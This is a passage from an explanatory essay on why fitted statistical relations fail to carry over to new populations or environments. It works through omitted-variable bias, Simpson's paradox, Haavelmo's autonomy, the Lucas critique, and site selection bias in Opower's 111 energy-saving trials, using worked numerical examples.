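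The slopes differ because a high dose is a stronger sign of illness in the second hospital than in the first. In the first, patients with high doses mostly have doctors who prescribe readily, so someone whose dose is one unit above average is only 0.2 units sicker than average. That extra sickness cancels 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the one unit gained from the drug. In the second, a patient with the same dose is on average 0.5 units sicker, which takes away 1.5 units, more than the drug adds.

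Econometricians call the error omitted-variable bias. If β is the effect of the input, γ the effect of the omitted cause, and δ the slope from a regression of the omitted cause on the input, then

fitted slope = β + γδ

Here β is 1 and γ is −3 in both hospitals, but δ is 0.2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Because δ depends on the mix of causes, the bias changes from place to place even if β and γ never do. This is a problem for anyone predicting in a new place, though textbooks usually present the bias as an obstacle to finding β in a single set of data. The grocer's ledgers have the same structure. In her first shop, the gap between prices was 20 + 100 × (0.40 − 0.025) = 57.5 cans, where 20 is the effect of the price cut and the rest arises because Lent made up a larger share of the cheap weeks than of the others. In her second shop, only the shares in the brackets changed.

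Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, derive the general formula for linear models with many inputs and several hidden confounders. The best linear predictor equals the vector of causal effects plus a bias that depends on the average squares and products of the confounders. They prove that if these averages differ between two environments, the best predictor also differs for some strengths of confounding. They also show that the standard remedy for covariate shift, which gives more weight to old cases whose inputs are typical of the new environment, does not help. At the first hospital, this reweighting would change the share of patients on each dose but not the average improvement at each dose. If U and N follow bell curves, those averages lie exactly on the fitted line, so the slope would stay at 0.4.

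An analyst also cannot tell from the second hospital's records what went wrong. Suppose the drug reduced improvement by half a unit per dose, and everything else that affected improvement was independent of the dose and had a variance of 4.5. If these quantities followed bell curves, the distribution of doses and improvements would be exactly the same as the second hospital's. An analyst with only those records could not distinguish a helpful drug in a hospital with varied patients from a harmful drug. Barboza and colleagues make the general point that if nobody has observed the confounder, observational data alone cannot establish that the causal effect has stayed the same.

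They also prove that, once severity is known, the distribution of outcomes after setting the treatment, P(y | do(x), u), does not depend on the mix. They add that the average treatment effect does change with the mix, but this is true only if the confounder is also an effect modifier, as Lent seems to have been in Chicago. In the drug example, raising everyone's dose by one unit adds one unit of improvement in either hospital, even though the expected outcome at a given dose can depend on the mix.

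### The true effect can be a poor predictor

The true effect, 1, is the right number for a hospital manager who is thinking of raising every dose. But in both hospitals it is a bad choice for an insurer who sees each patient's dose and wants to predict the improvement.

If the insurer predicts bX for some slope b, the error for each patient is Y − bX = (1 − b)N − (2 + b)U, so the mean squared error is (1 − b)² + (2 + b)² × Var(U). For four possible slopes, this gives:

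| Slope | First hospital, Var(U) = 0.25 | Second hospital, Var(U) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true effect) | 2.25 | 9 |
| 0 (ignoring the dose) | 2 | 5 |
| 0.4 (fitted in the first hospital) | 1.8 | 6.12 |
| −0.5 (fitted in the second hospital) | 2.81 | 4.5 |

The insurer would predict worse using the true effect, a slope of 1, than by ignoring the dose altogether. A patient on a high dose benefits from the drug but is also probably more ill, and a slope of 1 accounts only for the benefit. If doctors had chosen doses at random, doses would be unrelated to how ill patients were, and 1 would be the best slope for the insurer as well as for the manager.

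A fit from the other hospital also predicts worse than no fit at all. Whether it beats the true effect depends on the direction of the move. From the first hospital to the second, the old fit has the lower error, 6.12 against 9. From the second to the first, the true effect does, with 2.25 against 2.81. So knowing that a slope is causal is not enough to tell whether it will predict better than an old fit in a new place.

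### Simpson's paradox

Pooling data from several hospitals can also reverse the relation between dose and improvement, even when the relation is the same in each hospital. Suppose severity has a variance of 0.25 within each hospital, which gives a slope of 0.4 in each, but some hospitals treat much sicker patients than others. If the hospitals' average severities have a variance of 0.75, the variance of severity across all patients is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and the slope in the pooled data is −0.5. Reddy and colleagues created this pattern in a simulation where the outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Analyzing each hospital separately would restore the slope of 0.4, but not the true effect of 1, because severity still varies within each hospital.

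This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association disappears or reverses when one divides a population into groups. Edward Simpson's 1951 example had 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated, which suggests that the treatment had no effect. But treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men (61% to 57%) and women (44% to 40%). Men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and they made up only 13 of the 40 treated patients, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for men and women, as in the mixture formula, and women have more weight in the treated group's average.

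Simpson's paradox can occur within one population, because it comes from a difference in weights between the treated and the untreated. A change in the mix alters the weights from one environment to another. The arithmetic is the same, but either problem can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that no reversal can happen if the grouping variable is unrelated to the treatment. An effect modifier that is independent of the input therefore cannot produce Simpson's paradox, though such a modifier was enough to change the elasticity of demand for herrings.

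A related result, which Pearl calls the causal sure-thing principle, limits how much a change in the mix can alter a causal effect. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every group and does not move people between groups, it makes the outcome more likely in the whole population. So if a price cut raises sales in every kind of week, it will raise average sales under any mix, and the average effect will lie between the smallest and largest effects in the different kinds of week. An observed association can fall outside the range of the causal effects, as it did when the drug added one unit of improvement for every patient but the fitted slope was −0.5.

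Full reversals may be rare. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables had one, although it cautions that real data may not resemble these tables. But a forecast can fail badly without a reversal, as Blank's did.

A real reversal occurred early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compared the share of confirmed cases that ended in death in China, as of 17 February, and Italy, as of 9 March. Italy's rate was no higher than China's in any age group. Among people aged 70 to 79, it was 6.4% in Italy and 8.0% in China. Yet the overall rate was 4.4% in Italy and 2.3% in China, because the majority of Italian cases were in people aged 60 or over. By the paper's figures, 5.6% of Italy's patients would have died if China's rate at each age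 had applied to them. The older mix of patients therefore explains more than the whole gap, and Italy's lower rates within age groups made the gap smaller.

A change in the mix does not explain every change in these data. By 26 May, Italy's overall rate had risen from 4.4% to 13.7%. If the rates at each age had stayed at their 9 March levels, the change in patients' ages would have raised the overall rate only to 4.7%. Almost all of the increase came from higher rates within age groups. Among people aged 70 to 79, Italy's rate had already passed China's by 12 March, and it reached 25.8% by late May. von Kügelgen and colleagues note that Italy lost its advantage over China at about the time hospitals in parts of the country were reportedly collapsing. They also caution that these rates depend on who gets tested. Whatever the reason, the age-specific rates did not stay fixed. The analysts could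 separate changes in these rates from changes in the age mix only because both countries had recorded their patients' ages.

### When many small causes cancel out

The hidden causes discussed so far have been few and large. When there are many small, unrelated ones, such as the reasons 10,000 households buy more or less fish, their week-to-week variation mostly cancels out.

The same averaging protects against some changes in the mix. Suppose there are 400 minor reasons why somebody might buy a can of tuna from the grocer. Each has a 25% chance of applying in a given week and sells one can when it does, so she sells 100 cans in an average week. If each probability moves up or down by 5 percentage points over a few years, at random and independently, most of the changes cancel out, and her average weekly sales typically change by about one can. But if something raises all 400 probabilities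 by 5 points, her average rises by 20 cans, because the changes all go in the same direction.

A small amount of common movement is enough to defeat averaging. For n households whose purchases are equally variable, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of average purchases is

σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

where σ² is the variance for one household. As n grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and ρ stays. For the 10,000 households, a correlation of just 0.01 means that average purchases vary about a tenth as much as one household's, instead of a hundredth, and adding another million households would make almost no difference. A forecaster should therefore worry less about how many causes there are than about whether anything could move many of them together.

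Averaging gives even less protection against confounding. The biases from several omitted causes add up, and they partly cancel only if some are positive and others negative. Hotel managers who expect to be full raise their prices whatever the reason. A conference, a school holiday and good weather all increase both the price and the number of guests, so each biases the relation between price and bookings upwards. Hundreds of small causes can produce a large bias in this way, because whoever sets the input responds to their total.

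### What would keep the grocer's averages stable

If the mechanism for the outcome is fixed, two methods guarantee that P(Y | X) will be the same in a new environment, for any inputs that occur in both. One is to measure every cause that matters, so that no relevant u remains. If season is the only such cause and the grocer records it, her four averages will hold in any shop with these customers, whatever its share of weeks in Lent. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of causes grows. With 20 causes that are each present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, and she has only 100 weeks of records. If she assumed that the effects add up, she would need only 21 numbers, but that assumption could be wrong.

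The other way for a regularity to survive is for the distribution of the hidden causes at each input, P(U | X), to stay the same. This happens if neither the mix of hidden causes nor the way the input responds to them changes, or if the input completely reveals the hidden cause. Suppose the grocer had always charged 80 cents in Lent and a dollar in every other week. In any shop that followed this rule, 80-cent weeks would average 220 cans and one-dollar weeks 100, however many weeks of Lent its records contained. This would be the most stable regularity she could have, but it would be very misleading about the effect of price, because the gap would be 120 cans and a price cut adds only 20.

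Reddy and colleagues distinguish three cases by which variables the hidden cause directly affects. If it affects only the input, a change in the mix produces a covariate shift, and P(Y | X) stays the same. If it affects only the outcome, and the outcome produces the input, the change produces a label shift, and P(Y | X) generally changes. If it affects both, P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can both change. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes for each value of the hidden cause, P(X, Y | U), still stays the same, but using it requires measuring U.

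When someone sets the input instead of observing it, the weights are P_e(u) rather than P_e(u | x), because setting a price gives no information about the season. Fewer changes therefore affect the answer to the grocer's question than the answer to her supplier's. If she replaced her pricing rule but the share of weeks in Lent stayed at 10%, the supplier's best guesses would change, but she would still sell an average of 130 cans by charging 80 cents every week. If the share of weeks in Lent changed too, that average would change, but the price cut would still increase sales by 20 cans.

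## How did econometricians answer?

In July 1938, economists met in Cambridge to discuss the equations Tinbergen had fitted to business cycles for the League of Nations. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the meeting, which Hendry and Morgan (1995) published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch called Tinbergen's work perhaps the most important advance in the study of business cycles for years, but he denied that it tested any theory. Tinbergen had assumed that the relations he found in the data were of the same kind as those in economic theory. Frisch thought a relation in the data could be a by-product of several deeper ones and might fail when one of those changed.

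Frisch and his student Trygve Haavelmo agreed with Robbins that a fitted relation cannot be assumed to last. Robbins responded by relying on deduction, while they looked for deeper relations that would last longer.

### Haavelmo's car

Frisch called a relation autonomous if it survives changes elsewhere in the system. According to Cartwright's *A Case Study in Realism*, he also thought that more autonomous equations came closer to real explanations.

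Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to explain autonomy. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the pedal's position and the car's speed, which is enough to drive at a chosen speed on that road. But the relation depends on the state of every working part, so it may fail if any of them changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are much more autonomous because they would still hold.

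The relation would also fail on a hill, even with the car in perfect order, though Haavelmo did not discuss hills. Unlike a worn engine, which is a change in a mechanism, a hill is a change in a cause that the driver did not record. If she had tested the car on a typical mix of roads without noting their slopes, her results would be misleading in the Alps for the same reason that the grocer's ledger was misleading in the second shop.

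Herrings show how a change in one mechanism can spoil a relation that seems to have nothing to do with it. Suppose buyers want q = 100 − 2p thousand barrels at a price of p shillings, and fishermen supply q = 3p + w, where w measures how plentiful the fish are. The market settles where the two are equal:

p = 20 − 0.2w and q = 60 + 0.4w

An economist who knew neither equation could discover from the records that sales rise by 0.4 for each unit of w. Haavelmo called a relation like this, which combines two or more deeper ones, "confluent". If fishermen then buy faster boats and supply becomes q = 8p + w, sales become 80 + 0.2w. The effect of plentiful fish on sales has halved, but the demand equation still holds because buyers behave as before.

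Frisch warned that observation alone may not reveal the deeper relations, because those relations all operate at once. If w had been zero every year, the old records would contain only one point, 60,000 barrels at 20 shillings, and many different demand curves could pass through it.

Haavelmo also defined autonomy formally. He imagined the set of all structures that an economy might plausibly have, with a measure of how important or credible each part of the set is. The larger the part in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. Nobody could draw up such a set in practice, but the definition shows that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on which changes one considers. For example, the demand equation still holds if boats become faster, but it may not hold after a factory closure if it is an average over different kinds of household, as Blank's elasticity was.

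The economist Tjalling Koopmans used the word "autonomous" slightly differently. According to a discussion in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he called a relation autonomous if it could be moved from one model to another. The demand of one kind of household might meet this condition, but the demand of a whole town would not carry over to another town unless both had the same mix of households.

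### Why Haavelmo expected to find stable relations

Haavelmo thought it meaningless to claim that economic life has no constant laws, because no number of failed attempts to find one could prove that none exists. He asked instead what the world would have to be like for the search for such laws to be hopeless.

His answer depends on distinguishing a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. Potential influence is how much the outcome would change if only that factor changed. Factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular set of records is due to that factor. A naval blockade has a large potential influence on the supply of herrings, but its factual influence in peacetime records is zero.

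Haavelmo argued that the search for lasting relations would be hopeless if a very large number of factors could each have a considerable influence but usually stayed constant and only occasionally changed a lot. Suppose each factor has an independent 1% chance of a large change in any year. The share of years without any large change would be about 82% with 20 such factors, but only 13% with 200. A relation that assumed all 200 were constant would almost never hold for long.

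Haavelmo believed that economists were not in this position. When they try to list the important factors, he wrote, their imagination soon runs out, and many of the factors they do list turn out to have almost no factual influence. But the list may be short because economists lack imagination, and a factor may have no factual influence only because it has not changed yet. Haavelmo saw part of this problem himself, noting that relations in the data are often simpler than theory suggests, which tempts economists to discard the parts of a theory that would have explained a later break.

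He also admitted that no formal method can show which relation is deeper. In an example based on the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's theory of interest, banks that charge too little lend more than households save, and the excess lending pushes up prices. Suppose the banks protect themselves by raising their interest rate for as long as the excess lasts. If L is the excess, then

growth in prices = kL

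rise in the interest rate = cL

Prices therefore grow by k/c for every point the interest rate rises. Someone who took this relation as causal would conclude that higher interest rates cause inflation, but in this model they reduce it. The relation would hold perfectly until the banks changed their policy. Haavelmo wrote that finding autonomous relations is "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

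An official with that knowledge would know which changes to fear. He would still have to find out whether any of them had happened.

### The Lucas critique

For three decades, few economists pursued the subject. In *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, Hoover (2012) finds that Jacob Marschak took up autonomy in a 1953 volume, but that it became a major concern again only when Robert Lucas published his critique of policy evaluation in 1976. Lucas credited Marschak and did not mention Haavelmo. In *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, Qin (2014) links the disappearance of Frisch's ideas from textbooks to the habit of assuming that a theoretical model is already the correct structure. A student who assumes this has little reason to ask which changes the model would survive.

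Lucas's argument concerns people who look ahead. Suppose workers ask for a pay rise equal to the inflation they expect next year. The central bank aims for 2% inflation but acts slowly, so 80% of any excess over 2% remains a year later. If inflation is 7% this year, workers expect 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6% next year and ask for a 6% rise. An economist who compares pay claims with current inflation finds that each extra percentage point of inflation raises claims by 0.8 points.

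Then a new governor promises to act faster, so that only 20% of any excess will remain after a year. If inflation is 7% again, workers who understand the new policy expect 3% and ask for 3%. The slope has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, although workers still want a pay rise that matches expected inflation. An economist who used the old slope to advise on the new policy would have predicted that they would ask for 6%.

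Lucas concluded that economists should estimate what does not depend on policy, such as people's tastes and the available technology. They could then work out how people with those tastes would behave under each policy.

The mixture formula covers this case if we treat expected inflation as the hidden cause. Pay claims still respond to expectations in the same way, but the distribution of expectations at each level of current inflation has changed because workers reacted to a new policy. In Blank's town, some households left and the others went on buying as before, without anyone reacting to a policy. That is the kind of change that matters for the sharper version of Robbins's argument.

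Lucas's problem is easier than the official's in one respect. If workers understand the new policy, the economist can work out from it what they will expect, and so calculate the slope of 0.2 before any new data arrive. The official could not have used any theory of expectations to work out how many sausage-eaters would leave town. But some workers may not believe the new governor. If only half believe the governor, the slope will be 0.5, and the economist again needs to know the proportions of two groups. Lucas's remedy also does not address a change in the mix of tastes.

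The best-known example is the Phillips curve. Suppose inflation equals the rate people expect, plus half a point for each point unemployment is below 5%, or minus half a point for each point it is above. While everyone expects 2% inflation, an economist will find a stable line that predicts 1.5% inflation when unemployment is 6%. If governments then let inflation rise until people expect 7%, inflation will be 6.5% at the same unemployment rate.

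Hoover replied that some factors had varied too little by the 1960s for anyone to estimate their effects, since earlier periods of high inflation had been short and otherwise unstable. For example, suppose expected inflation raises actual inflation one for one, and an economist has 20 years of data with random yearly errors of about one point. If expectations varied by only 0.2 points, and independently of unemployment, her estimate of their effect would typically be wrong by about 1.1, so she could not distinguish the effect from zero. If they varied by three points, the typical error would be about 0.07.

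The failure of the Phillips curve is also poor evidence for Lucas's explanation in particular. Oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s, and such a rise can increase inflation and unemployment together even if nobody changes their expectations about policy.

### Looking for breaks in the past

In *Exogeneity* (1983), Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard proposed a way to check whether a relation survives changes in how its input behaves. They called an input super exogenous if an economist can estimate the relation without also modelling how the input came about, and if the relation stays the same when the process that generates the input changes.

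Engle and Hendry later developed this into a formal test. An economist models the input's history and looks for dates when its behaviour shifted. She then checks whether the relation between the input and the outcome shifted on the same dates, for example by adding an indicator for each date to the regression. If those indicators help explain the outcome, the relation depended on how the input used to behave.

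The grocer could try this by dropping her Lent discounts after 100 weeks and choosing her prices with a weighted coin for the next 100. The difference in average sales between her two prices would fall from 57.5 cans to about 20, so price was not super exogenous for the relation in her ledger. If she had recorded the season, she would find that average sales at each price within each season had stayed the same, so those relations would pass.

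This improves on Keynes's advice to divide the records into shorter periods, because the economist knows where to look for a break and has a reason to expect one there. It can also detect the problem that worried Lucas, if policy changed during the period recorded. But it doesn't help when the input has always behaved the same way, because there is no shift to examine.

The test can also miss a coming change in the mix. Suppose the price of herrings in Blank's town had followed three different policies over 30 years, and the elasticity had stayed at about 1.3 under all of them. Price would pass the test, and the official would have good reason to trust the elasticity after another change in pricing policy. But he would have no new reason to trust it after a factory closure changed the mix of households, because that mix had stayed the same for all 30 years.

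Cartwright sees a deeper difference between this approach and that of the Cowles Commission, the American research group that developed Haavelmo's ideas. The Cowles economists wanted to control the economy by first understanding its structure. In her account, Hendry and his colleagues try to "go direct for control", using models that predict what will happen to y if someone changes x without describing the inner workings. This requires less economic theory. But an economist who does not know the parts of a system cannot work out what a new arrangement of them would do, and has to rely on the kinds of change that have already happened.

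### When the average moves

Hendry also studied forecasts that had gone badly wrong. He and Michael Clements concluded that the main cause is usually a shift in the average level of the variable being forecast, and that other problems with the model, including changes in its slopes, tend to do less damage.

Suppose the grocer's weekly sales vary around an average of 100 cans with a standard deviation of 10. If she predicts 100 every week, her typical error is 10. Then a rival closes and her average rises to 130. If she still predicts 100, her forecasts will be about 30 cans too low on average, and her typical error will be about 32. A change in a slope is often less harmful because the errors it causes can cancel out. If she predicts sales from the temperature and the true slope changes, her forecasts will be too high in some weeks and too low in others, but still right on average as long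 as the average temperature and average sales stay the same.

This fits the mildest change in the mix, where a hidden cause only adds to the outcome. If most failures were like this, Robbins's problem would be less serious than it looks, because the forecaster would have to replace only one number. But Hendry and Clements worked mainly on national economic statistics over time, and a new town can differ from an old one in more ways than a country changes in a year. A change in slope is also hard to notice while the input stays close to its usual value.

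A forecaster can protect herself from a shift in level without knowing what caused it. One simple method is to predict that next week's sales will equal this week's. After the rival closes, the grocer's typical error with this method is about 14 cans, compared with 32 if she keeps using her old average. But her error would also have been 14 in the quiet period, when the old average gave her 10. With these numbers, the simple method is better if the average has moved by more than 10 cans.

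Of the replies considered so far, only this one works when nobody knows anything about the new mix. But it starts to work only after the forecaster has seen results from the new conditions, so it cannot help with a shop that has not opened yet. It also cannot predict the effect of a price cut.

### Estimating the mix

Economists can also estimate how households differ and use those estimates to calculate the total for a new population. This can work even for a mix of households that has never occurred, if enough of the old data come from places with different mixes.

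Suppose an official has data from two towns. Friday households buy 20% of the herrings in the first town, where the elasticity is 1.7, and 60% in the second, where it is 1.1. If each kind of household has the same elasticity in both towns, then

0.2a + 0.8b = 1.7

0.6a + 0.4b = 1.1

where a is the elasticity of the Friday households and b that of the sausage-eaters. The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 2.0. For a third town, where Friday households buy 80% of the herrings, the official can predict an elasticity of 0.8, which is lower than either of the figures he started with.

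The prediction depends on the two towns differing only in their shares of the two groups. If the sausage-eaters in the second town also had better access to other fish, the two equations would give wrong answers, and two towns are not enough to reveal the mistake. A third town with a known mix would provide a check.

Usually nobody has recorded which household is which. Random-coefficient demand models deal with this by treating tastes as numbers that vary from buyer to buyer. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes developed the standard version in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (1995), a study of the American car market. In simplified form, the share of buyers who choose car j is

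s_j = ∫ P(j | prices, β) dF(β)

Here β describes a buyer's tastes, such as how much she cares about price or size, and F is the distribution of tastes in the population. P(j | prices, β) is the probability that a buyer with those tastes chooses car j. The integral is the weighted average from the mixture formula, with tastes as the hidden cause.

The way buyers switch between cars helps show how much their tastes vary. If the price of a small car rises and most of its lost buyers choose other small cars, many of them probably cared about size or price. If they spread across all the other cars in proportion to sales, there is less evidence that tastes differ in this way. Economists usually have to assume a shape for the distribution of tastes, such as a bell curve, and then estimate its centre and width.

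To predict demand in a new country, an econometrician would replace F, the distribution of tastes in the original data, with the distribution in the new country. She can link some tastes to traits that surveys measure, as Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes did with income. For the remaining differences in taste, she must either find data from the new country or assume that their distribution is the same as before. If she assumes this, she still faces a smaller version of the original problem, because those tastes may be distributed differently in the new country.

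Partial knowledge of the new mix can still be enough for a decision. In the herring example, if Friday households buy a share s of the herrings, the market elasticity is 2 − 1.5s. A price cut increases the fishmongers' revenue only if the elasticity is above 1, so they need to know whether s is below two-thirds. If they know that s is between 40% and 60%, they can cut prices knowing that revenue will rise. If s could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.25, and they cannot tell whether revenue would rise. If they know nothing about s, they can only place the elasticity between 0.5 and 2.0, and that range assumes the new town has no third kind of household.

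### Heckman on policies that nobody has tried

The economist James Heckman treats the same problem as a question of policy. His *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999) lists forecasting the effects of policies "never previously experienced" among the main uses of causal models. He writes an outcome as a function of its causes, Y = F(X₁, …, X_N), and defines a causal effect as the change in Y when one cause varies and the others stay fixed. Some causes may be unobserved, but it must be possible to vary each one separately.

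A model of this kind can sometimes express a new policy as a combination of familiar changes. Even if no government has ever taxed herrings, old price data can predict how a tax of one shilling would affect demand, provided the tax affects buyers exactly as a price rise of one shilling does. The forecast could fail if shoppers overlook a tax that is not on the price label.

A policy can also change the mix of people it affects. Suppose 30% of unemployed people volunteer for a training course that raises their earnings by £2,000 a year but would raise everyone else's by only £200. If the government makes the course compulsory, the average gain will be 0.3 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 200 = £740. Even a perfect study of the volunteers would give the wrong forecast, because it would contain no information about the people who stayed away. Heckman and Edward Vytlacil later developed methods that use differences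 in how easy it is to take part. Suppose people are more likely to attend if they live near the college, and how near they live is unrelated to what they would gain from the course. Researchers can then compare areas to estimate the gain for less eager participants, but not for people who would not attend even if they lived next door.

These methods need good estimates of how different people respond, and economists have struggled to get them. Heckman reports that by the mid-1960s most economists saw the Cowles programme as an intellectual success and an empirical failure. He judged in 1999 that economic data had "not yielded many stable structural parameters", even after economists had replaced the Cowles models with more detailed ones based on tastes and technology. This is a problem for both Lucas's and Haavelmo's remedies, which depend on finding such parameters.

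Some economists turned to natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident affects some people but not others like them. According to Heckman, these economists measure the effects of existing policies and consider it impossible to predict the effects of untried ones. He complains that many of their studies stand alone, because effects measured in different places are hard to combine without a shared model.

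## How much do measured effects differ from place to place?

Results are easier to combine when researchers run the same experiment in many places. If they assign the treatment by lottery, the treated and untreated groups in each place have the same mix of hidden causes on average, so confounders don't bias the comparison. The difference in the groups' average outcomes then estimates the treatment's average effect on people there.

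Trials in two towns may give results that differ by more than chance would explain, for several reasons. Effect modifiers may be more common in one town, as Friday households were in Blank's town after the factory closed. The treatment people received may have differed, perhaps because one town had better-trained staff. Or a mechanism may operate in only one town, such as a local rebate that rewards the same behaviour as the treatment. Only the first reason involves a change in the mix alone. Hidden causes that only add to the outcome leave the effect unchanged, so trials test whether effects carry over to new places but provide little evidence about whether average levels do.

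### The same letter in 111 places

The American company Opower designs letters that compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Electricity companies pay for the letters and usually leave out a random group of customers for comparison. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collects the results of 111 of these randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 electricity companies.

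The letters reduced electricity use by 1.31% on average, but the estimates ranged from 0.50% to 2.63%. If every large electricity company in the country sent the letters, first-year savings would be $695 million under the lowest estimate and $3.62 billion under the highest. Differences in the letters probably explain little of this range, since their design hardly varied. Some companies sent them more often, but Allcott estimated that a typical difference in frequency would change the saving by only about 0.06 percentage points.

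How much the effects vary also depends on the units. Relative to their average, the effects varied 57% more when Allcott measured them in kilowatt-hours than when he measured them as percentages. A forecaster would therefore do better to assume the same percentage saving in a new place than the same saving in kilowatt-hours.

Effects can vary a lot between households even within one programme. *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2024) studied a similar randomised programme that saved households an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month. It predicted each household's savings from characteristics such as past electricity use and home value, and the predictions ranged from about 1 to 33 kilowatt-hours. The average could therefore change a lot if the programme moved to a place with a different mix of households.

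### Separating real differences from chance

Even if the letters had exactly the same effect everywhere, 111 trials would give 111 different estimates, because each trial has a limited number of households. A hierarchical model separates this sampling error from real differences between places. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, uses a standard version:

θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

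Y_i ~ N(θ_i, σ_i²)

The first line treats the true effect in place i, θ_i, as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The second treats the trial's estimate, Y_i, as the true effect plus a sampling error with standard deviation σ_i. Researchers can calculate σ_i from each trial's data and then estimate μ and τ from all the trials together.

If the sampling errors are of similar size, the variance of the estimates is roughly τ² + σ², where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is the typical standard error. In the Opower trials, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of 0.18, so τ is about √(0.45² − 0.18²) = 0.41. Differences in the true effects therefore account for most of the variation in the estimates.

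Small trials can miss variation between places. In the 1980s, officials asked 200 American job-training centres to take part in randomised trials, and 16 eventually agreed. Allcott reports that Heckman and Jeffrey Smith could not rule out that the training had the same effect at every centre. But with about 270 people per centre, the trials could have missed considerable differences.

The model also improves the estimate for each place by moving it towards the overall mean, and it moves noisier estimates further. If the trial that found a saving of 2.63% had an average standard error, the best estimate of the true saving there would be about 2.42%. If the same figure had come from a small trial with a standard error of 0.8, the best estimate would be about 1.59%.

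A forecaster needs to distinguish uncertainty about the average from uncertainty about a new place. With 111 trials, the average saving is almost certainly between 1.2% and 1.4%. But if the true effects follow a bell curve with τ = 0.41, the savings in 95% of places fall between about 0.5% and 2.1%. More trials would narrow the first range but not the second.

Researchers often report I², the share of the variation in measured effects that is real rather than sampling error, calculated as τ²/(τ² + σ²). It is about 84% for the Opower trials. An effect with a high I² can still be easy to predict, because very large trials have little sampling error, so almost all the variation between them is real even if there is not much of it. For example, Vivalt's I² was 96% for the effect on school enrolment of conditional cash transfers, which are paid to families that meet conditions such as sending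 their children to school. Yet this effect was among the most predictable in her data.

### Why the first ten trials misled

The range from 0.5% to 2.1% is only reliable if the new place is like a random draw from the same population as the 111 places. Neither Mitchell's 166 business cycles nor the early Opower trials met this condition. The average saving was about 1.7% in the first ten Opower trials and 1.26% in the next 101. Ten trials chosen at random from the 111 would typically have an average within about 0.14 percentage points of the average for all 111, but the average for the first ten was about 0.4 points higher.

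Allcott calls this site selection bias. The companies that joined early tended to serve richer and more environmentally minded customers, who also responded more to the letters. Many companies started with their heaviest users, who saved more, and added other customers later. An earlier experiment, in about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those in Opower's first ten trials.

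Medicine has a similar problem. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear a neck artery was fairly effective, and surgeons soon performed it almost twice as often. But the trials had accepted only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates. Allcott cites a later study that found higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. The treatment itself differed between the trials and these hospitals, and perhaps the patients did too.

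### Reweighting an effect for a new place

If the old and new places differ in characteristics that somebody has measured, it may be possible to correct for them. Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim worked out general conditions under which a causal effect found in one place can be calculated for another. Their simplest transport formula is

P_new(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P_old(y | do(x), z) P_new(z)

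The formula takes the treatment's result for each kind of person z in the old trial and weights it by how common that kind is in the new place. It resembles the mixture formula, except that the groups here are measured.

Suppose the letters save 1% in homes with gas heating and 2% in homes with electric heating. In a town where 12% of homes have electric heating, the average saving is 1.12%. For a town where 36% do, the formula predicts 0.64 × 1% + 0.36 × 2% = 1.36%. The prediction is correct if homes with the same kind of heating have the same average saving in both towns.

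But suppose only households that read the letters save anything, and nobody has recorded which ones do. Those that read them save 2% with gas heating and 4% with electric heating. In the first town, half of the households of each kind read the letters, which gives the savings of 1% and 2%. In the second, only a quarter do, so the savings are 0.5% and 1%, and the true average is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.68%. The formula still predicts 1.36%, which is further from the truth than the first town's unadjusted 1.12%.

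Reweighting an average effect works only if, within each measured group, the unmeasured effect modifiers have the same average influence in both places. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) lists hidden effect modifiers as a reason to expect the relation between treatment and outcome to vary between environments. Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that the old trial must include every measured group found in the new place. A trial with no electrically heated homes, for example, cannot show how such homes would respond.

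Allcott tested this kind of correction on Opower's first ten trials. He had data on 508,000 households, including their heating, income, house size and past electricity use, and tried to predict the average saving in the 101 later trials:

| Method | Predicted saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Use the average of the first ten trials | About 1.7% | 1.26% |
| Reweight the households to match the later places | 1.67% | 1.26% |
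| Adjust with a linear equation | 1.92% | 1.26% |

Reweighting hardly helped, and the linear equation made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and the later places had about three times as many of them, so the equation predicted a larger saving there. But the later places saved less, for reasons the household data did not capture. Across the 101 places, Allcott found no correlation between predicted and actual savings.

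Savings fell by about 0.17 points for each year later that a trial began. Allcott could explain just under a third of this decline with characteristics of the places and companies, such as local income, environmentalism and who owned the company. But 61 of the 101 later places lay outside the range of the first ten on these characteristics, so nobody could have learned from the early trials alone how such places respond.

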